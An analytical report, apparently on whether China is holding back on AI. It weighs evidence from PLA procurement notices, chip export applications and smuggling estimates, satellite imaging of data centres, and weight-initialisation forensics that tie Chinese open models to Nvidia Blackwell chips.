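A request shows only that a unit wanted something, while an award notice also names the supplier and often the price. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The number rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The 2,090 notices that stated a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is around a thousandth of Chinese military spending, but it leaves out every classified contract.

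A contract award does not prove that the system was delivered, as The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) points out. For example, Russia's security service, the FSB, hired a company in Kazan to build Pauk ("spider"), an AI system that would scan the news for opposition activists and forecast protests. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, the developers never produced a stable service. An outsider who saw only the contract would have overestimated the FSB's abilities.

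| Trace | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for bids | A unit wanted the system | Whether any company could build it |
| Award notice | The unit chose a supplier | Whether the supplier delivered, and whether the system worked |
| Public display | A prototype exists | Whether it performs as advertised, and whether the army bought it |
| Weapon recovered in combat | Somebody built it and used it | How many exist, and how much the software did alone |

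### What the PLA has asked for

Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for AI on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar, or a deepfake system that could draw on material in at least ten languages. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

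Some requests bear directly on regime survival. One was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and another for software to score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had joined. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. If they were soldiers, the requests fit Horowitz's argument that autocrats distrust their own armed forces. But they could also be ordinary counter-intelligence, since any army might screen its soldiers for gambling debts that expose them to blackmail.

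In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick, two of the same researchers, published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on notices that run into 2026. It describes several requests for systems that use DeepSeek's models. In one, the PLA sought a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. The system might turn an officer's orders into flight plans or assign targets, but the published description is not detailed enough to tell which. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a simulated network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. It had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison.

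The PLA was adapting models that commercial laboratories had already trained. McFaul and Bresnick know of no government programme that builds more capable ones. Investigators looking for frontier training runs inside the military could therefore find none while military use of AI grew quickly.

McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot use public notices to make comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI or to assess how extensively it uses American chips. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task because many covered several tasks and others gave too little detail. They also left out links to individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, so readers have to ask them for the source to check a quotation.

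However, other researchers have found similar documents. The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of procurement notices from six months of 2025 that called for DeepSeek-based tools. Reuters saw a dozen (Taipei Times, 2025). It also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support missions by itself at 50 km/h. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed, or whether anyone had fulfilled a 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs.

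### Requests for American chips

In July 2024 a PLA unit asked to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core hour is one processor core running for one hour, so the request equals about 1,140 cores running for a year. It is not possible to tell from this figure how many Nvidia chips the unit would have used. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, probably how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. It planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. Sixteen chips can run and adapt models of that size, but training a frontier model takes thousands.

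Washington had banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, so the laboratory was requesting restricted chips. The request does not show whether it got them. Other PLA bodies also sought restricted chips. Costello's analysis for the data company WireScreen, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), covered more than 3,800 procurement records. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA bodies sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for the A100 or A800. Thubron (*China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*) cautions that not every attempt can be shown to have succeeded and that many records concern a single server with eight chips.

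Some buyers did obtain restricted chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes procured at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200 chips for its management school in October 2026. That purchase is poor evidence of weapons work, but the university's cybersecurity school had also rented servers with eight H200s each to fine-tune AI models.

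The people who interpret these records have their own interests. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter export controls, and published two days before a congressional committee was due to discuss those controls. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and told The Wire China that the country has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". The two sides disagree about where the PLA gets its chips and how much the American ones matter, but neither suggests that the PLA is doing without AI.

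### Chinese military writers' doubts

The best evidence of caution comes from Chinese specialists writing for one another. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Authors from PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16.

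The writers' most specific complaints are about data. Some military records exist only on paper, and the services struggle to share what they have. China has little recent combat data, and its exercises are too gentle to make up for that. Other writers distrust the models themselves. They say that nobody can explain why a neural network recommends a particular action, that an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs, and that no test could cover every situation in a war. Some fear that errors would kill civilians or friendly troops, or start a war between great powers.

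These doubts are mostly technical, as are most of the remedies the writers propose, such as simulated data, common standards and dedicated test sites. At least one writer urges caution in using military AI, but they generally want China to develop it. Bresnick also notes that the US Department of Defense shares many of these concerns, so they are not unique to an authoritarian army.

The sample cannot show how common such doubts are. Bresnick's search paired AI with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find writers who worry about escalation. Censorship may have removed harsher criticism. Almost all the articles also predate ChatGPT.

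Doubts about AI command are more political. Unlike technical objections, they should persist as the software improves, because they concern sharing power with a machine. The South China Morning Post describes a PLA team that built an AI commander and gave it supreme authority, but only in computer war games. The principle that "the Party commands the gun" reserves real authority for the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces.

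At the end of 2024, the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, published an article saying that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment" because it lacks self-awareness and because someone must be accountable, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). In 2026 the paper warned that AI models' tendency to agree with their users was a "severe threat" to command, according to another South China Morning Post report. War on the Rocks found that the number of Chinese articles insisting on the human commander's final authority had risen from 45 to 153, although some of that rise may reflect more writing about AI.

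Politics can also cause technical problems. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, argues that Chinese intelligence officers avoid giving their superiors unwelcome news, so military AI may learn from distorted data. But politics may also push the PLA towards AI. According to an article published by the Royal Australian Air Force, Xi's purges of senior officers have made China rely more on AI to compensate for weakened command. War on the Rocks reports that only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members remain. Probasco and colleagues likewise say that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weak officers.

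The PLA kept buying AI throughout. CSET found nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020, the first year of Bresnick's articles, and thousands of requests followed in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, PLA researchers reported that a DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, while other PLA bodies were awarding contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. The doubts seem to have affected what the PLA buys more than how much it buys. Many requests are for software that advises commanders, which few writers would object to. The PLA is less cautious about individual weapons. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise and track targets, or fly in formation, with little human intervention.

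### Autonomy in Russian drones

Russia has fired thousands of drones at Ukraine, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, publishes details of the parts it finds in them. No comparable wreckage exists for China, which has not used its modern weapons in a major war.

In June 2025 HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a small Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module sold for robots and other machines that process images on board. HUR inferred that the drone could also navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, which would help where Ukrainian jamming blocked satellite signals. That month Ukrainian officials also reported a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera in a new version of the Shahed, the long-range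 drone that Russia first obtained from Iran.

The hardware is good evidence that these drones can process images without a distant operator. It does not show what the software does with the images. The same module could:

- keep the drone on course without satellite navigation;
- follow a target that an operator has already chosen;
- choose a target itself.

Only the third would let a machine decide whom to attack. Investigators would need to identify it by recovering the software and finding the rules for starting an attack, or by watching a drone pick a target while it had no radio contact. HUR published a list of the V2U's parts, so outsiders can check the hardware more easily than the claim about target selection. Ukrainian specialists have also found some Shahed-type drones with cameras and modems that could let an operator steer them. Such a radio link suggests that a person may have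 been in control, but it does not prove that anyone was using it.

Ukrainian officials and Russian manufacturers both have reasons to exaggerate what these drones can do. HUR publishes its findings on its War & Sanctions website to press foreign governments to stop the flow of parts, and alarming descriptions help that cause. One Ukrainian general wrote that the new Shahed could find and strike targets without outside commands, but a parts list cannot establish that. Russian manufacturers exaggerate to win orders. In 2022, photographs of a crashed KUB-BLA drone in Kyiv led to reports that Russia was using AI weapons, largely because the drone's maker had advertised AI-based recognition. Gregory Allen, an American defence analyst, examined the evidence that May and concluded that Russia probably had not used such weapons yet.

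Wreckage is also a skewed sample, because investigators see drones that crashed or failed more often than drones that exploded on their targets. A few examples are also not enough to estimate what share of the fleet carries the same computer. Even so, the finds of 2025 are strong evidence against any claim that Russia keeps AI out of its weapons. They are weaker evidence about authoritarian rule, since Ukraine has built drones with automatic guidance for the same reason, to keep them working under jamming.

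### What holding back would look like

If the PLA were holding back on AI, there would be signs of it beyond its procurement website. Units would cancel open tenders and stop requesting AI chips, whether Chinese or American. Suppliers that depend on military AI would lose revenue and staff. Military universities would file fewer AI patents after a year or two, and units might advertise for more human translators and image analysts to do the work instead. If the PLA turned down systems that had performed well in trials, that would be especially informative, because a lack of capability could not explain it.

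If China were holding back only on autonomous weapons, the PLA would keep buying software that advises commanders. But its tenders for armed drones would require a person to approve each attack and require the supplier to prove that the drone could not fire without approval.

Secrecy could easily make some procurement records look like evidence of restraint. The notices that CSET studied are no longer online, so an analyst starting today would find far fewer records of what the PLA bought in 2023 and 2024. Some buyers conceal their names. According to Costello, sellers hide American chips in servers labelled as domestic, and C4ADS found restricted chips buried in large mixed orders.

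A fall in public notices could mean that the trials had worked. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only ones, so if the PLA liked a prototype, it might place the larger order through one of those. A drop in notices is therefore about as likely under concealment as under restraint (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Suppliers' accounts, job advertisements and patents would distinguish the two better, since they should show a decline if the PLA stopped buying and continued growth if it only stopped publishing notices. They are not conclusive either, because state-owned arms makers can hide a good deal inside their subsidiaries.

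A busy procurement record is much harder to fake than an empty one. The award notices from 2023 and 2024 list 3,789 separate bidders. The PLA could plant a few notices to mislead foreigners, but not this many, because it would have had to persuade thousands of companies to compete for contracts that did not exist. The records are therefore strong evidence that China was not holding back on military AI in general, though they cannot rule out narrower limits on software that chooses targets or launches nuclear weapons.

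## Chips, data centres and rented computing power

The PLA's public requests for American chips are often small, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A cluster of that size costs billions of dollars and can use as much electricity as a city. It leaves traces in company accounts, customs records and satellite images, so outsiders can estimate how much compute a country has. To judge whether the country is holding back, they also have to estimate how much more it could have had.

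### Counting China's chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The total includes chips that China bought legally, made itself or obtained through smugglers, plus those that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Each chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by the H100's. For example, Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Each is worth about 0.15 of an H100, so together they add 224,000 H100-equivalents.

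| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and estimated shipments |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Court cases and press investigations |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Tenders and reports on data centres abroad |
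| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four estimates' low ends to the sum of their high ends. The four estimates are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction, so if their errors are independent, a true 90% range would be narrower, at about 2.2 to 4 million.

Legal chip imports can be estimated with the most certainty because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Domestic production is less certain and depends partly on foreign components. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Epoch expects about a third of Huawei's chips to use foreign memory from stockpiles or smugglers, because Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that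 AI chips need. If Chinese laboratories run short of domestic chips, foreign restrictions on supply are therefore a better explanation than Chinese restraint.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, and these known cases came to almost 300,000. It also made a separate estimate by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handled.

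Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply 125,000 in total, while a rate of 10% would imply a million. A single case can also change the estimate. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives at the American server maker Supermicro to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

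Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trading partners' records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. But smuggling would also produce this gap, since an exporter breaking American rules has a reason to hide the destination. A Chinese importer has no such reason, because selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch.

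The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit. The H20's memory is fast enough that the chip may run finished models better than an H100 can, so the total probably understates how much AI China can run. It may overstate how much AI China can train, because Huawei's software uses less of each chip's computing power than Nvidia's does.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power from what its AI services need. Chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. If deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, that takes 431,000 chips, and another 128,000 for training brings the total to almost 560,000. ChinaTalk then assumes only 20% of all the chips China owns or rents are working at any moment, which again gives 2.8 million.

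The match is less impressive because it depends on the assumed percentage. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million. The method also cannot detect restraint, because it attributes the gap between 560,000 and 2.8 million to chips in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. Chips that a cautious government had left idle, or that a secret programme was using, would fall in the same gap.

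Official Chinese figures are a better check. A reader of the April estimate pointed to a government speech giving China's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a million billion operations a second. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, which is faster but less precise. The official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it counts 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China alone was 1.8 million.

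### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

In November 2026, ChinaTalk published results from a new model of Chinese compute. In it, chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of the total, but a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters than most chips in China. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative. They imply a national total of around 6 million, but much of the increase from April's 2.8 million may come from the change of model rather than growth in China's compute.

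Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk calculates that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

Renting computing power in this way was legal until November. The US Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia in contracts lasting five to seven years. Signing such a long contract would be unwise for a company that expected its government to cap AI training soon.

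Distance from China does not seem to prevent Chinese engineers from training models on chips abroad. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. ChinaTalk suggested in April that delays in sending data overseas would make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, but those delays hardly matter once the data is next to the chips.

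### Whether China asks for more than it can get

Researchers can compare the computing power a country uses with what it could get, and the amount it requests with the amount others allow. These comparisons are more useful than the size of the country's chip stock, which does not show whether it is holding back.

Chinese developers do not seem to have chips to spare. A Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times reports that the start-up Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and apologised in October for limiting use of an update. In mid-November, DeepSeek began restricting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free more compute for training. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba said shortages had repeatedly slowed their research.

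Export applications are more specific evidence because they show how many chips companies wanted. In November, a committee of the US House of Representatives released figures on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China.

| Request | Chips sought | Chips allowed | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 879,000 | Washington |
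| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Washington |
| ByteDance and Alibaba data centres in Southeast Asia | 1.12 million | None | Washington |
| Alibaba and ByteDance purchases, January 2026 | More than 200,000 each | Special cases only | Beijing |

Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* gives the overall figures, and Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* gives Alibaba's. The published accounts do not make clear how far the requests overlap, so an analyst should not add the figures together.

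The 1.12 million chips would have gone to ByteDance's and Alibaba's own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies were already renting abroad. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the purchase would have cost more than $33 billion.

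Applying for a licence costs far less than buying the chips, and companies that expect officials to cut their requests have a reason to exaggerate. But the 879,000 chips approved for sale to China would meet buyers' actual demand only if the applications had asked for almost four times what they wanted. Alibaba and ByteDance also proposed edits to the conditions that Washington planned to attach to H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

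American rules explain the size of the cut. The US government capped exports to China at half of sales to American buyers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that this cap would allow about 890,000 chips, and the approvals came close to that number.

This is strong evidence that China's largest technology companies are not holding back on compute, though the government could still be more cautious than they are. But state bodies have also sought foreign chips. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked organisations that sought restricted technology through cloud services in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that banned Nvidia B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by state-owned China Telecom. If Beijing wanted less compute in the country, it could have disciplined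 these bodies more easily than private companies.

### When Beijing told companies to stop buying

On one occasion the Chinese government itself restricted purchases of foreign chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Within days, ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about large orders, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). In early January, the Chinese government told technology companies to pause purchases of the chip. A week later it told some of them that it would approve purchases only in special circumstances.

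China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips looked like restraint because neither a foreign ban nor a lack of means could explain it. The United States had just lifted its ban on selling them to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000. The H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could previously buy, and no Chinese chip matched it for training. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that feared frontier AI would have had good reason to refuse them.

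The details of China's H200 restrictions point to industrial policy rather than caution about AI. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) summarises a week of reports that officials were reviewing imports to avoid undermining domestic chipmakers, and were considering a quota requiring H200 buyers to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips as well. University research laboratories were among the possible exceptions, although a government worried about advanced AI would have little reason to favour researchers. Beijing was also requiring new chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

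The quota is the most informative detail, because it would have made companies buy extra chips. In the earlier example, the refusal of foreign chips left an analyst thinking restraint about 55% likely and protection about 45%. A government that wants less AI might have a 2% chance of considering such a quota, while one that wants to help its chipmakers might have a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, which lowers the probability of restraint to about 11%.

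These reports rely on unnamed sources, and officials may have had other motives. Bloomberg reported that Beijing planned to keep the chips out of the armed forces, government agencies and state-owned companies for security reasons. But Huawei's rising output and the growth of Chinese rentals in Johor would be hard to explain if Beijing wanted less compute overall. Beijing seems to have given up some compute in 2026 in the hope of a larger and more secure supply later.

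The freeze did not last, which is further evidence against restraint. According to Business Today, China first allowed H200 sales in the quarter that ended in July, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from them in the following three months. At $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what Washington had approved. This gap alone doesn't establish that China was turning down compute again. Beijing's continuing limits on purchases may explain some of it, but Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China, including approved ones.

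### The American rule on rented compute

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, Russia and some other countries access to the equivalent of more than about 750 H100s. The rule adds together data centres that share work so that customers can't evade the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

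ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. The rule also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media app. Officials would have to check that a customer was not using those chips to train a language model. ChinaTalk estimates that for every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028, or about half a year if the rule stops half of it.

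Washington's threat to cut off Chinese companies' access to computing power also helps test whether they are holding back, because companies that were would have little reason to replace what they lost. According to the Wall Street Journal article, Chinese AI companies are already exploring ways to use data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. China's commerce ministry condemned the rule as an abuse of export controls, but this is weaker evidence than the companies' efforts, because Beijing objects to most American controls whether or not they hurt.

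The rule will make later evidence harder to interpret. If Chinese developers train fewer large models in 2027, the obvious explanation will be that other countries denied them computing power. Restraint would become plausible only if they also left domestic chips unused, or if Washington granted licences and Chinese companies did not use them.

### What satellites can find

Large clusters need so much power and cooling that commercial satellites can photograph the equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei runs its own chips, and Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch estimated its size:

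1. Analysts measure the cooling equipment, which limits how much heat the buildings can shed and therefore how much power the chips can use. The four buildings with dense cooling could support about 286 megawatts.
2. They compare this with the site's other equipment. Its substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230.
3. They look for signs that each building is running, such as water vapour, parked cars and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch did not count it as operational until May.
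4. They infer which chips are inside from Huawei's sales, because satellites cannot see them.

Three of the buildings were running by August, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the compute at the largest American site. The weakest step in the estimate is converting electrical power into computing power. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same electricity as the chips assumed here, so if the buildings held smuggled Nvidia chips, the estimate from the same images would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

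Local officials claim 146,000 petaflops of AI compute for the whole Horinger area, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). This is believable only if they are counting 16-bit operations, which would make it equivalent to about 148,000 H100s, enough to include the Huawei site and its neighbours. In 8-bit operations it would be equivalent to only 74,000, less than Epoch's estimate for the Huawei site alone.

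Physical checks can also expose exaggeration. In August, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported that a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia had entered operation, with 2 gigawatts planned and room for a million AI chips. Analysts from the consultancy SemiAnalysis visited in September, and Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that Envision had built 120 megawatts. American companies exaggerate too. According to Tom's Hardware, satellite images suggested in January 2026 that an xAI site in Tennessee had cooling for only 350 megawatts, although the company had claimed a gigawatt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applied similar methods to a separate xAI data centre, Colossus in Memphis, and to one in the UAE,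 so outsiders can also use these methods to compare China with the Gulf states.

Empty racks in a Chinese data centre are weak evidence of restraint, because China has plenty of electricity and buildings but too few chips, and local officials have often built data centres ahead of demand. Epoch uses a reported figure of about 76% for the share of Horinger's racks in use, which leaves about a quarter empty.

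### How a state could hide a cluster

A government that wanted to hide its AI work could put a cluster where high electricity use would attract no attention. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests aluminium smelters and industrial parks near large dams. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, 100,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would need about 210 megawatts, which a large smelter could plausibly disguise. Satellites might spot rows of cooling towers that a smelter does not need, but builders could avoid that by cooling the chips with river water. An analyst might then have to notice that the smelter was shipping very little aluminium for the power it used.

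A government could also divide the cluster among ten sites of 21 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary data centres. But training one model across them would be slower and harder, because the chips would spend more time waiting for data from the other sites. CSIS says China is reportedly already training models across several data centres, so splitting a cluster is practical.

CSIS expects that outsiders might discover major Chinese advances one or two years late. It gives no example of a hidden cluster, so this is informed speculation. The coverage of public databases is a firmer basis for estimating the chance of detecting one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a typical AI chip is more likely than not to be missing from it, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Epoch finds many sites through company announcements,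 news reports and social media, which would be little help in finding a secret one. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the verified figures for China as a minimum for similar reasons.

Counting chips as they leave the factory or cross a border avoids some of this problem, because a hidden cluster still needs chips. But the range of estimates is too wide to reveal a hidden cluster. The lowest and highest figures in ChinaTalk's April range differ by 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirty clusters of 100,000 each.

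Staff are harder to hide than chips. When DeepSeek advertised for a data-centre engineer in the city of Ulanqab, analysts suspected it was building there, and Bloomberg then reported plans for a gigawatt of capacity. Outsiders may soon learn more about rented chips too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

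### Knowing where chips are but not what they do

Even a complete map of China's data centres would not show which ones were training frontier models. DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor and gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. ByteDance could use the chips there to recommend TikTok videos or to train a language model, and the building would look much the same in satellite images. At Horinger, officials say that over 80% of the computing capacity serves customers in Beijing, but that figure doesn't show what the customers use it for.

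The same problem arises with American companies that publish far more about themselves. Google reports its finances in detail, yet Epoch AI can only estimate that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents available at the end of 2025. Military use is even harder to measure. ChinaTalk found essentially no public trace of it and had to guess at it when estimating demand.

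National totals of computing power are poor evidence about frontier training, which is the use of AI that rulers afraid of losing control would want to limit. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese training, including that of smaller models, needed about 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the national total. If Beijing had secretly stopped or doubled all this training, the change would have been far smaller than the margin of error in the national total.

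## What released models reveal

A data centre that trains language models can look like one that runs video recommendations, but a finished model sometimes contains traces of the chips its developers used. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published a method for finding these traces in models with open weights. DePue calls it checkpoint forensics, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Outsiders can also compare when models come out, how capable they are, who can download them and what safety tests their developers publish.

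### How starting weights identify a chip

Before training begins, software fills a model's weights with numbers that look random. A generator calculates them from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who uses the same seed and settings gets the same sequence. PyTorch, the most widely used software for this work, splits the calculation among many threads that run in parallel on a graphics chip. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has.

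Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, and positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 workers share it.

| Position | Whose number lands there with 48 workers | Whose number lands there with 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
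| 40 | Worker 40, first number | Worker 40, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The two layouts are identical for the first 40 positions and differ after that, so anyone who knows the seed can use the positions from 41 onwards to tell how many workers there were.

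Real chips have far more workers. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 processing units. In the newer Blackwell generation, the B200 and B300 have 148 and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* in Tom's Hardware. Each unit runs 2,048 threads, or workers, when the set of weights is large. That gives a Hopper chip 270,336 workers, a B200 or B300 303,104, and a GB200 or GB300 311,296.

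Training then changes nearly all the starting numbers. Some survive, mainly those attached to symbols that never appeared in the training data, and others keep a faint statistical resemblance to their original values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce the survivors. With so many combinations, a few were bound to match well by luck, so he tested the best ones on weights he had left out of the search. He calculated that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest results for the six models he highlights ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

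### Six models that match Blackwell

Four Chinese companies released the six models from April 2026 onwards. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the B200 or B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash match the GB200 or GB300. Earlier models from the same companies match Hopper. American rules require a licence to export Blackwell chips to China, and nobody has reported one for these companies, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

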